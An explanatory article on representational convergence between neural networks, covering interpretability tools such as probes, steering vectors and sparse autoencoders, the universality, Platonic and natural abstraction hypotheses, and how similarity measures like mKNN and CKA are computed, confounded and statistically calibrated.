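# Representational convergence between neural networks as evidence that concepts can be read off by observation

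## What it means for networks to share a concept, and why it matters for method

Representational convergence is the growing similarity between the internal representations of separately trained neural networks as they become larger or more capable. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a training process adjusts automatically using data. Two networks that start from different random weights and train on different data will end up with very different weights. Yet both often represent the same photographs or sentences as similar to one another, and researchers sometimes find parts in both networks that respond to the same thing.

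Representational convergence matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so researchers have to find that out. If separately trained models converge, this takes much less work, because findings about one model carry over to the next. Some researchers go further and hold that the world fixes the concepts any capable model will have, so one can discover a model's concepts by looking inside it, without starting from a theory of minds. Whether the evidence supports them depends a good deal on what it means to "share a concept".

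### Activations and features

InceptionV1 is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When it receives a photograph of a dog, it processes the image in layers of neurons, and each neuron outputs a number called its activation. The activations of a layer form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. This vector is the network's representation of the photograph at that layer, though "representation" can also mean the whole map from inputs to vectors. A language model given the sentence "The spaniel barked" similarly produces a vector at every layer for each word or piece of a word.

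A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, sometimes in a single neuron. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to dogs' heads whichever way they face. They generated an image to excite the neuron as strongly as possible and collected the real photographs that excited it most. Both suggested that it detects dog heads.

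Many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. Olah and colleagues call these neurons polysemantic. One in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They also found a layer with a clean car detector, followed by a layer that spreads the car information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, making those neurons polysemantic. Their explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. This is possible because a space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. It works provided that few of the features occur together, and cars and dogs seldom fill the same patch of a photograph.

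For this reason, researchers usually look for a feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. If v is the dog direction and a is the activation vector, the amount of "dog" in the input is the dot product v · a = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + …. This is large when a points the same way as v. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a furriness direction, along which a spaniel would score high and a truck low.

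The assumption that networks encode features this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form looks false because, for example, several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Many examples support the weak form, but Lee and colleagues object that it is nearly impossible to refute. They conclude that a claim about linear features has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. So "the dog feature of a language model" is shorthand for something like the direction at the twelfth layer that separates sentences about dogs from other sentences in a particular dataset.

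### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier or regression that reads a chosen property from a model's activations. To build a dog probe, a researcher collects sentences about dogs and about other things, records the model's activations on each, and fits a weight vector w and a threshold so that w · a is high for the dog sentences, where a is the activation vector. The researcher has to choose the concept in advance, and the choice can decide the result. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Neel Nanda and others on a small language model trained only on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black stones against white ones were 62 to 75 per cent accurate, which might have suggested that the model had no simple representation of the board. Probes for "my" stones against "your" stones were 99 per cent accurate. Sharkey, Chughtai and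 colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that even a successful probe detects only a correlation, and the model may never use the information.

Steering partly closes that gap. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations while the model runs, replacing a with a + αv for some strength α. If v is the dog direction and adding it makes the model start to write about dogs, the direction affects behaviour and is more than a by-product. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes probes and steering as the two working meanings of linear structure, one a measurement and the other an intervention.

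A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a learned direction, and each f is the amount of that direction present. The dictionary usually holds far more directions than the layer has neurons, and training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many non-zero f's at once. Afterwards a person or another model reads the texts that most activate a given direction and, if they are all about dogs, labels it "dog". The best-known case is a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers turned it up, the model's answers drifted towards the bridge. The label is still a guess about what the direction represents, and the feature may also activate on text that doesn't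 fit the label, as the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) illustrates.

Researchers can use these tools to ask whether InceptionV1 and a language model share the concept of a dog. They can't compare the networks' vectors entry by entry, because the two spaces have different dimensions and unrelated axes. They can instead give the networks matched inputs, photographs for one and captions for the other, and see whether a feature in each rises and falls on the same pairs. This would show only a modest kind of sharing. Olah and colleagues warn that a fur texture detector and a sophisticated detector for dogs' bodies could be highly correlated and still differ in important ways. Researchers would also need to check whether both networks place dogs near wolves and far from trucks, and whether the feature plays the same part in later computation. The word "feature" is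 itself ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call by that name: a neuron, a direction, a dictionary item of a sparse autoencoder and a component of a circuit. Two networks might match on one of these and differ on another.

### Three hypotheses about convergence

The version of the idea that interpretability researchers use goes back to *Zoom In*, which Olah and colleagues wrote at OpenAI. They put forward three claims and called all of them speculative:

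1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand as they can features.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

The dog detector in InceptionV1 shows what Olah and colleagues mean by a circuit. Over three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and at the end the network joins them in neurons that respond to both. The network could have detected dogs more crudely, from eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that it did not.

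The third claim is universality. They offered only what they called anecdotal evidence for it, that a couple of low-level features such as curve detectors turn up in several vision networks. They modelled their list on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, and they noted that Schwann's third was badly wrong. If universality holds in its strongest form, they wrote, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" that serves for every model. If it mostly fails, researchers would have to pick a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

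Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks with different training objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about one both reflect the same underlying events, so networks that model either kind of data well enough should come to represent the same things as similar. Their evidence comes from measuring how much the nearest neighbours of the same items overlap in vision and language models, and they limit the hypothesis to systems that learn to do many tasks.

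The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) summarize in *Natural Abstractions* as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. The argument is that most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference at a distance, so any mind that has to predict the system's effects will do well to learn the same short summary of it. The hypothesis also holds that human concepts are roughly these summaries.

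An introductory article by AISafety.info uses the example of a wheel. Describing it atom by atom would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, but we can work out nearly everything about how it affects the rest of a car from its shape, its rotation and a few other quantities. Wentworth has since worked on a mathematical version of the idea, called natural latents.

The three hypotheses concern different objects, though people often conflate them. Universality is about individual parts of networks, such as a dog detector or a circuit. The Platonic hypothesis is about the geometry of a whole representation space. Huh and colleagues describe a representation f by its kernel, the table of inner products K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩ for all pairs of inputs. If one network's vectors are a rotated copy of another's, the two kernels are identical, even if no neuron in the first network matches any neuron in the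 second. The kernel also doesn't determine which circuits produced the vectors. Conversely, two networks could each have an excellent dog detector but represent almost everything else differently. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about concepts, in whatever form a mind may hold them. It covers people and aliens as well as artificial networks, and it is the only one of the three whose statement includes a claim about human concepts. Evidence for one hypothesis therefore supports the others only with further argument.

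### From convergence to a method

The inference that leads from convergence to a way of doing research has five steps.

1. Separately trained models converge.
2. The cause is the world, and not shared training data, shared architecture or the measuring tool.
3. What the models share is recognisable to people.
4. So a researcher can find a model's concepts by observation, without a prior theory.
5. This includes the model's goals.

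Few writers assert the whole chain. Huh and colleagues argue mainly for the first two steps. An AISafety.info article comes close to asserting all five, but only if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, and it says we don't know whether it is. If the hypothesis is true, the article says, there is no fundamental barrier to interpreting even a superintelligence, and with luck alignment could be a matter of locating a concept such as niceness inside the AI and forming a goal from it. Forming a goal from a concept differs from reading off the goal the AI already has.

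Step 1 is the easiest to measure. Researchers compute similarity scores between whole representation spaces, match individual features across models, and move probes or steering vectors from one model into another to see whether they still work. They use statistical controls to estimate how much of a score would have appeared by chance.

Step 2 needs evidence that can separate the possible causes of agreement. Two language models trained on much the same web pages may agree because of the pages. Two sparse autoencoders may return similar dictionaries partly because both look for sparse directions. Huh and colleagues add a sociological worry that researchers who want human-like systems, and who all use the same kinds of chip, may be steering every model towards the same representations. Controlled comparisons can help separate these causes. So can mathematical explanations of why learners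 would converge, since a theorem makes explicit which assumptions about the world and the learner its conclusion depends on. If step 2 fails but step 1 holds, interpretability tools would still usefully carry over between today's models, but we would lose the reason to expect them to carry over to a system built differently.

Comparing networks with people is relevant to step 3, which can fail even when step 1 succeeds. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) using Fourier transforms, a method its investigators understood only in retrospect. Many networks could share that method without anyone recognising it at first sight.

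Step 4 does not follow strictly from the first three. Even if we can understand every concept in a network, we may still have no way to locate them, and researchers have to decide what counts as a concept in a network before they can find any. The evidence here is the track record of existing methods, in particular how much the methods that start without a list of concepts have found, and how much unstated theory they relied on.

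Step 5 is the most ambitious. "Dog" is a predictive concept, one that a system uses to describe or predict its environment, and nearly all the evidence for convergence concerns such concepts. Goals seem to be different, since two chess players can share every concept in the game and still want opposite results. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Philosophical accounts of what a goal is and experiments that look for goals inside models both bear on this step.

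### Observation first and theory first

On the observation-first view, researchers should find a model's concepts by studying it and form theory afterwards. Olah and colleagues compare interpretability to biology after the microscope, when Robert Hooke drew cells long before anyone had a theory of them. They want researchers to study networks empirically and make falsifiable claims about them. Someone who understands a circuit, for example, should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. Olah and colleagues can also point to neurons that nobody had thought to look for, which respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and coarse detail on the other, and seem to help the network find the edges of objects against a blurred background. A researcher on sparse circuits argued in a reply to Wentworth's *Why Not Just Train for Interpretability?* (2025) that observers don't need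 the right assumptions at the outset. Sparse autoencoders rest on one crude guess, that few features are active at a time, and might well have produced garbage. Instead, their features seem closer to the model's real concepts than neurons are, so researchers can add another constraint, see whether the features improve, and repeat.

On the theory-first view, one must know what a goal or an agent is before one can recognise it inside a model. In the *2018 Update* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares suspected that present concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" were too confused to support precise work, and admitted to having trouble explaining either without talking nonsense. MIRI calls the remedy deconfusion and models it on the history of infinity, a subject on which the best mathematicians of 1700 were as confused as a ten-year-old. Wentworth offers a biological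 case in a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast. The bacterium *E. coli* seems to be doing something agent-like, and biologists have large dynamical models of its chemistry, but they have no good way to get from the models to the agency. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2023 version) accordingly puts resolving confusions about agency and abstraction before interpretability. Wentworth also proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, so one can believe in convergence and still reject step 4. Wentworth still thinks observation is necessary, and the 2025 essay compares guessing how a network divides up the world to drawing a map of New York City without going to look at it. One reader of that essay had trained a language model on DNA, hoping to find a single neuron for each of two well-known binding sites, and instead found a group of neurons that each responded to one position within them. The reader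 took this as support for Wentworth, though finding it had required sifting through a great many neurons.

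## Measuring similarity between whole networks

To show that separately trained models converge, researchers need a way to compare vectors that don't share a coordinate system. Even networks of identical design have this problem, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that most measures therefore give the same score regardless of how the neurons are ordered.

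Researchers get round this by comparing how each network relates the inputs to one another. The procedure has three steps.

1. Choose n inputs, run them all through both networks, and record the activation vectors at one layer of each.
2. Compute each network's kernel, the table of similarities between every pair of inputs.
3. Compare the two tables.

The researcher Ilia Sucholutsky calls this measuring "the similarity of similarities" in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). Neuroscientists had long used such tables to compare brain areas, people and species. The choice of measure at step 3 matters a great deal.

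### Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) uses only the largest entries in each row. For input i, let N_A(i) be the k other inputs most similar to it in network A, and N_B(i) the k most similar in network B. The score is the average share of these lists on which the networks agree:

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here |…| counts the inputs on both lists. A score of 1 means every input has the same k neighbours in both networks, and 0 means no input shares a neighbour across the two.

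Suppose we have six captioned photographs, and that an imaginary vision model turns each photograph into a vector of two numbers while an imaginary language model does the same for each caption. If all the vectors have length 1, they lie on a circle and an angle is enough to describe each of them. The closer two angles are, the more similar the inputs. With k = 2:

| Input | Vision model | Two nearest | Language model | Two nearest | Shared |
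|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0° | dog, wolf | 40° | dog, sled | 1 |
| dog | 20° | wolf, cat | 60° | sled, cat | 1 |
| wolf | 30° | dog, cat | 85° | sled, dog | 1 |
| sled | 90° | truck, car | 75° | wolf, dog | 0 |
| truck | 120° | car, sled | 140° | car, wolf | 1 |
| car | 130° | truck, sled | 145° | truck, wolf | 1 |

In the vision model the dog is 10° from the wolf and 20° from the cat. In the language model it is 15° from the sled, 20° from the cat and 25° from the wolf, as might happen if texts often mention dogs and sleds together. Only the cat is among the dog's two nearest neighbours in both models, so the dog scores 1/2. Across all six inputs, the models share five of a possible twelve neighbours, so mKNN is 5/12, or about 0.42.

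That is hardly better than chance. If the two networks were unrelated, each neighbour on A's list would have a k/(n − 1) chance of being on B's list too. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that the expected score is therefore k/(n − 1), which here is 2/5 = 0.40. Small sets also produce some odd neighbours. The truck's second neighbour in the language model is a wolf 55° away, because nothing else is closer.

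If we rotate all the language model's points by 90°, or double the length of every vector, the neighbour lists and the score stay the same. If we move the cat 20° further from everything else in the vision model, its cosine similarity to the dog drops from 0.94 to 0.77, but every list stays the same. So mKNN doesn't depend on rotation, scale or exact distances. It also doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours within a list or on anything outside the list.

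### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the whole table. Let the rows of a matrix X be network A's vectors for the n inputs, let the rows of Y be network B's, and subtract from each column its average. Linear CKA, the simplest version, is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖…‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, who proposed CKA for this purpose, show that the formula is really a comparison of the two similarity tables. With K = XXᵀ for the first network's table and L = YYᵀ for the second's, it becomes

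CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

with each sum running over all pairs of inputs. This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, if we read each table as one long vector.

CKA also ignores rotation and overall scale, but it depends on distances, and large contrasts dominate it. For the six inputs above it is about 0.77, although CKA has a high chance level with so few inputs. Both imaginary models put the cat and the dog far from the truck and the car, and this affects the score far more than the sled's change of neighbours. So the same two models can look very similar on one measure and roughly unrelated on another.

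Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity measure should ignore rotation and overall scale, but not every invertible linear transformation. Some researchers had argued that it should ignore all such transformations, including those that stretch some directions and shrink others, because the next layer of the network could undo them. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, such a measure will in general give every representation the same score. This is because, for n inputs, some linear transformation carries any set of n independent vectors to any other. They added that training is sensitive to stretching, and that the same directions tend to be large in networks with different starting weights.

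Kornblith and colleagues also proposed a sanity check. They trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random weights, then tested whether each layer of one network was most similar to the layer at the same depth in another, as it should be. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for linear regression and between 1.4 and 15.1 per cent for several versions of canonical correlation analysis, an older statistical method. The gap was much smaller for transformers, the design behind today's language models, where every measure did reasonably well. The researchers also found that wider networks were more alike, and that networks trained on two different sets of small photographs had similar early layers but not similar later ones.

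### Seventy-eight vision models

Huh and colleagues put the question of convergence in its present form when they proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. They first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They then switched to mKNN, arguing that CKA is too strict because it takes into account exactly how dissimilar an orange is from Bill Gates, which could reasonably differ between models. They also built a hybrid that applies CKA only to near neighbours, and the trend became clearer as they narrowed the neighbourhood. Their reason for preferring mKNN is sensible, but they settled on it after another standard measure had shown little, so their results are much stronger evidence about neighbours than about overall geometry.

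Their first experiment tested 78 vision models on 19 classification tasks the models had not been trained for. They counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80 per cent of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and computed mKNN within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places and k = 10. Models that solved more tasks were more alike, while the weak models differed from the strong ones and from one another.

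The make-up of the sample complicates this a little. Of the 78 models, 61 were ResNets, an older family of image networks. One of these was untrained, and many others had learned from artificial images. We would expect networks trained on different kinds of artificial image to differ, so some of the effect may come from the models' training data rather than their capability. Shared training data may also account for some of the agreement among the strong models.

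### Comparing images with text

Models that learn from different kinds of data offer a better test. A language model can't take a photograph as input, so researchers give the vision model n photographs and the language model their captions. Row 7 of the vision model's table then corresponds to the seventh photograph and row 7 of the language model's table to its caption, so researchers can compare the tables as before. If the models agree, the words "apple" and "orange" should be about as similar in the language model as pictures of the two fruits are in the vision model, to use an example from Huh and colleagues' project page.

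For this experiment, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, eleven language models from three families, and five kinds of vision model in various sizes. They averaged the language model's vectors over the whole caption. They also tried using the last vector alone, but it showed no strong sign of alignment. They didn't know in advance which layers would correspond, so they scored every pair of layers and kept the highest result.

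The better a language model was at predicting web text, the better it aligned with the vision models, and the relationship was nearly linear. Larger and better vision models also aligned better with the language models. CLIP, a vision model trained on images and their captions, scored highest, but further training on ImageNet's category labels lowered its scores. Language models that aligned more closely with the vision model DINOv2 were also better at choosing sensible continuations of everyday scenes and at solving school mathematics problems, though the improvement in mathematics came abruptly, among the best-aligned models.

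This is stronger evidence than the first experiment, because the quirks of a collection of photographs can't easily explain why the representations in a model that has processed only text resemble those in a model that has processed only images. But all the vision and language models in this test were transformers, so their shared architecture could also be a cause.

The captions could also be a cause. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley who has advised three of the four authors, objected in Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia images and texts contain very similar information by design, whereas most of what we come across resists translation. Huh and colleagues had tested part of this. They took images with very long descriptions, had a language model shorten the descriptions to various lengths, and measured alignment again. Denser captions gave higher scores, as one would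 expect if the two models were representing the same scene and a short caption left out much of it. An mKNN score therefore depends on the test data as well as the models.

### How large is 0.16?

The best score in the Wikipedia experiment was about 0.16, meaning that a photograph's ten nearest neighbours and its caption's ten nearest neighbours had, on average, between one and two items in common. Huh and colleagues asked whether this is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain, but did not answer the question.

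With k = 10 and n = 1,024, the chance level k/(n − 1) is 10/1,023, a little under 0.01, so 0.16 is about sixteen times what unrelated models would score. Keeping the best of many pairs of layers raises the score somewhat, which null calibration can correct for, but the gap is too wide for chance to explain. The overlap is also present at the top of the lists. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) recomputed the score on the same 1,024 pairs for DINOv2 and one of the original language models, and got 0.135 for k = 10 and 0.058 for k = 1. So for roughly one input in seventeen, both models had the same nearest neighbour out of 1,023 candidates.

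A comparison with chance shows that the models share something, but not how much they could have shared. To estimate that, we need the scores of closely related models on the same data. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, measured several such pairs on the Wikipedia set. Some were the image and text halves of systems trained to match pictures with captions, and others were two models of the same modality.

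| Pair compared on the Wikipedia set, k = 10 | mKNN | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models (chance) | 0.01 | calculation |
| SigLIP 2, image half and text half | 0.08 | Herbst and colleagues |
| DINOv3 (images) and Qwen3-8B (text) | 0.14 | Herbst and colleagues |
| Best image–text score in the original study | 0.16 | Huh and colleagues |
| CLIP, image half and text half | 0.20 | Herbst and colleagues |
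| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, images and text | 0.22 | Herbst and colleagues |
| Two language models | about 0.5 | Herbst and colleagues |
| Two vision models | 0.54 | Herbst and colleagues |

A score of 0.16 is low compared with the maximum of 1, but systems built to align images with text reach only about 0.2 on these captions. One of them scores half as much as models that never trained together. But two vision models agree about three times as much as a vision model and a language model do. Most of what vision models have in common, at least as measured by mKNN, is therefore not shared with language models.

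Some of the shortfall comes from the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy. On two sets of photographs with cleaner captions, Herbst and colleagues found scores above 0.3 for separately trained image and text models, and confirmed that shortening the captions lowers the score. In *Dynamic Reflections*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025) gave what they called a partial answer to the question about 0.16, using short videos, each described by ten people. With a single frame and a single caption, the best pairing of an image model with the older language models scored 0.18, close to the original result. When they gave the vision model many frames and the language model several captions, the score rose to nearly 0.4 in some cases, without retraining either model.

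The score of 0.16 probably understates how much these models have in common, though the real overlap is probably still partial. An mKNN score is also an average over all the inputs, so it could come from good agreement about animals and none about buildings, or from a little agreement about everything. That difference matters more than the average to a researcher hoping to find a particular concept in a particular model.

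### Limits that the authors set

Huh and colleagues acknowledged that their argument might fail, first, because some information is available in only one modality. Language may not be able to convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to imagine a photograph that expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". Two models can't converge on information that one of them never receives. They therefore suggested a more careful version of the hypothesis, in which alignment is limited by the information the two kinds of input share and by the capacity of each model. They did not know whether these limits would matter in practice. Efros thinks they do, and points out that people go to art museums instead of just reading the catalogue.

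They left out special-purpose systems because a program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each may do best with shortcuts that don't reflect reality beyond its task. Specialisation may be less of an obstacle to convergence than this suggests. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports significant alignment among 59 scientific models, whose inputs included text encodings of molecules, three-dimensional coordinates of atoms and protein sequences. But all 59 are models of matter, so the result doesn't show whether systems as different as a protein predictor and a lane-keeping program would also align.

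Not every field had converged when Huh and colleagues wrote. Robotics had no standard way to represent the state of the world, which they attributed partly to expensive, slow hardware that limits how much varied data anyone can collect. They predicted that other modalities would eventually follow vision and language.

Measured similarity can also depend on the choice of test inputs. Christopher Wolfram, who studies representational similarity in language models at the University of Chicago, told Quanta Magazine that a result on one dataset may not carry over to a more unusual one. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original study, accepts that no single paper can settle the question, since any picture or sentence could be tested, but he thinks cases of agreement explain more than cases of disagreement. Focusing on agreement is a reasonable way to look for a scientific law, but it is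 riskier for someone relying on convergence to interpret a new model, because a concept borrowed from one model would be misleading on inputs where the two models disagree.

Similarity scores can't settle the sociological worry that researchers are producing the convergence themselves, because every model available for comparison comes from the same field.

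## Which similarities survive statistical controls

More capable language models usually have more neurons in each layer (width) and more layers (depth). In February 2026, Gröger and colleagues showed that width and depth can each raise a similarity score even when two networks have nothing in common. The scores that Huh and colleagues offered as evidence of convergence might therefore have risen partly because the models were bigger. Three more groups re-examined that evidence later that year, using many of the same models, and the four groups disagree about what the models share.

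### How size alone raises a score

CKA depends on how each neuron in one network varies together with each neuron in the other. Layers of d_x and d_y neurons give d_x · d_y such pairings. If the networks are unrelated, every covariance is zero in the long run, but on a finite number of inputs n it will be a little above or below zero. For uncorrelated neurons with a variance of 1, its expected square is 1/(n − 1), so the squares add up to an expected

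d_x · d_y / (n − 1)

This sum is the numerator of CKA, apart from a factor that cancels. The denominator also grows with width, but more slowly, so CKA rises. Two unrelated networks with 1,024 such neurons each, tested on 1,024 inputs, would have a CKA of about 0.5, and with 4,096 neurons each, about 0.8. The chance level for real networks is lower, because their neurons are correlated and their vectors spread over fewer directions.

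This happens because, in a space with many dimensions, a modest number of random vectors are all nearly perpendicular to one another. Each network's similarity table then has large values on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and values near zero elsewhere, so any two such tables look alike. Gröger and colleagues call this the width confounder. They prove that in a simple model of two networks with a partly shared signal, CKA approaches 1 as width grows, however weak the signal is. mKNN largely avoids the problem because its chance level doesn't depend on width.

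The depth confounder comes from keeping only the best-matching pair of layers, as Huh and colleagues did. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 possible pairs, while two 2-layer models have four, and the best of 768 chance results is likely to be higher than the best of four. When Gröger and colleagues filled imaginary models with random numbers, the best CKA score rose steadily as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

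### Re-pairing the photographs and captions

Their remedy is null calibration, which estimates the score that two models, such as a vision model and a language model, would get if their inputs were paired at random.

1. Score every pair of layers and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each photograph has a random caption, using the same shuffle at every layer. Score every pair of layers again and keep the highest.
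3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times, and find the threshold τ that only the top 5 per cent of scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

Shuffling how the two networks' inputs are paired leaves each network's vectors unchanged, so width and depth raise the shuffled scores too. The correction subtracts a threshold based on the shuffled scores from the raw score, then divides by 1 minus the threshold. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1, while a raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17.

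Gröger and colleagues applied this to the original 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). For each measure, they computed the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
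| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs because the calculation takes a lot of compute. The contrast between the global measures and mKNN is large, and it reappeared when the researchers compared video models with language models.

Calibration removed much of the growth in global similarity, but all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both global and local measures. The dispute is therefore about whether similarity increases with capability, which is the strict sense of convergence.

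Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. They named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, whose *Categories* discusses relations. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis because two models with identical geometry must have identical neighbours, but models with identical neighbours may differ in geometry.

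They also concluded that models agree on which items are near one another but not on how near. They based this on a version of CKA that counts only very close points, whose calibrated score fell to about zero at its narrowest setting. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because that setting leaves hardly anything in either table to compare. According to Koepke and colleagues, a photograph and its nearest neighbour in the vision model DINOv2 have an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 on this dataset. If the vectors have length 1, the narrowest setting turns 0.8 into roughly two billionths. The next setting turns it into 0.45, and alignment was significant there.

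### Calibrating a maximum

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that calibration may have removed the trend in CKA. The chance level of CKA varies from layer to layer because it depends on a layer's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions its vectors spread over. The threshold for a best-of-all-layers score tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the best real match.

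Suppose a small language model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one has a best score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.35. The calibrated scores are 0.375 and 0.31. The larger model has a higher raw score but a lower calibrated score, perhaps only because one of its layers has an unusually high effective dimension.

To test this, Shi and colleagues compared language models of increasing size within four families. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over the vision models.

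| Family | Parameters | Raw | After calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend survived only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. For three of the families, the researchers had forecast the thresholds from each model's own features before computing any similarity scores for the new models. When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or end of each network, calibrated CKA still rose with size in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

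That seems right, though their evidence doesn't establish global convergence either. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contribute only three sizes each, and three models fall into a perfect order by chance one time in six. Choosing the best layers can't be the whole explanation, because calibrating every pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The two groups also got different results with the version of CKA that corrects for small samples. Its chance level is zero at every layer, so calibration should hardly affect its trend. Shi and colleagues found that calibration didn't affect it, whereas Gröger and colleagues saw the trend disappear. But the figures aren't directly comparable, because one group measured the trend within families and the other measured it across all the models.

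Preprocessing may be a more serious problem, because it affects mKNN as well. Huh and colleagues had clipped unusually large activations before scaling each vector to length 1. With clipping, Shi and colleagues found trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN at the middle layers of BLOOMZ. Without it, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92, so the larger models were less similar to vision models. This is one family at one depth, but a routine technical choice reversed a result that had survived calibration.

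### Neighbours among millions

Koepke and colleagues argued in April 2026 that two models can agree on a set of only 1,024 photographs because the set contains no better candidates. If there is only one other car, both models will probably pick it as the nearest neighbour of a car. With millions of images, the models may make different but reasonable choices, with the vision model picking a car in the same pose and the language model picking a caption that names the same model of car.

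The original 1,024 items remained the queries, while the pool of possible neighbours grew first to a million Wikipedia pairs and then to 15 million pairs from the web. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1, so the two models had the same nearest neighbour for only about one query in a thousand. Both results are still far above chance, which at k = 10 is less than one in a million.

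Two sizes of OpenLLaMA had the same nearest neighbour for about 60 per cent of queries at every pool size up to a million, and two sizes of DINOv2 for 35 to 45 per cent. The fall in agreement between images and text therefore isn't just a result of the task becoming harder for any pair of models. Agreement still fell as the pool grew when Koepke and colleagues chose the best layers afresh at each size, tried other vision and language models, and replaced the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words.

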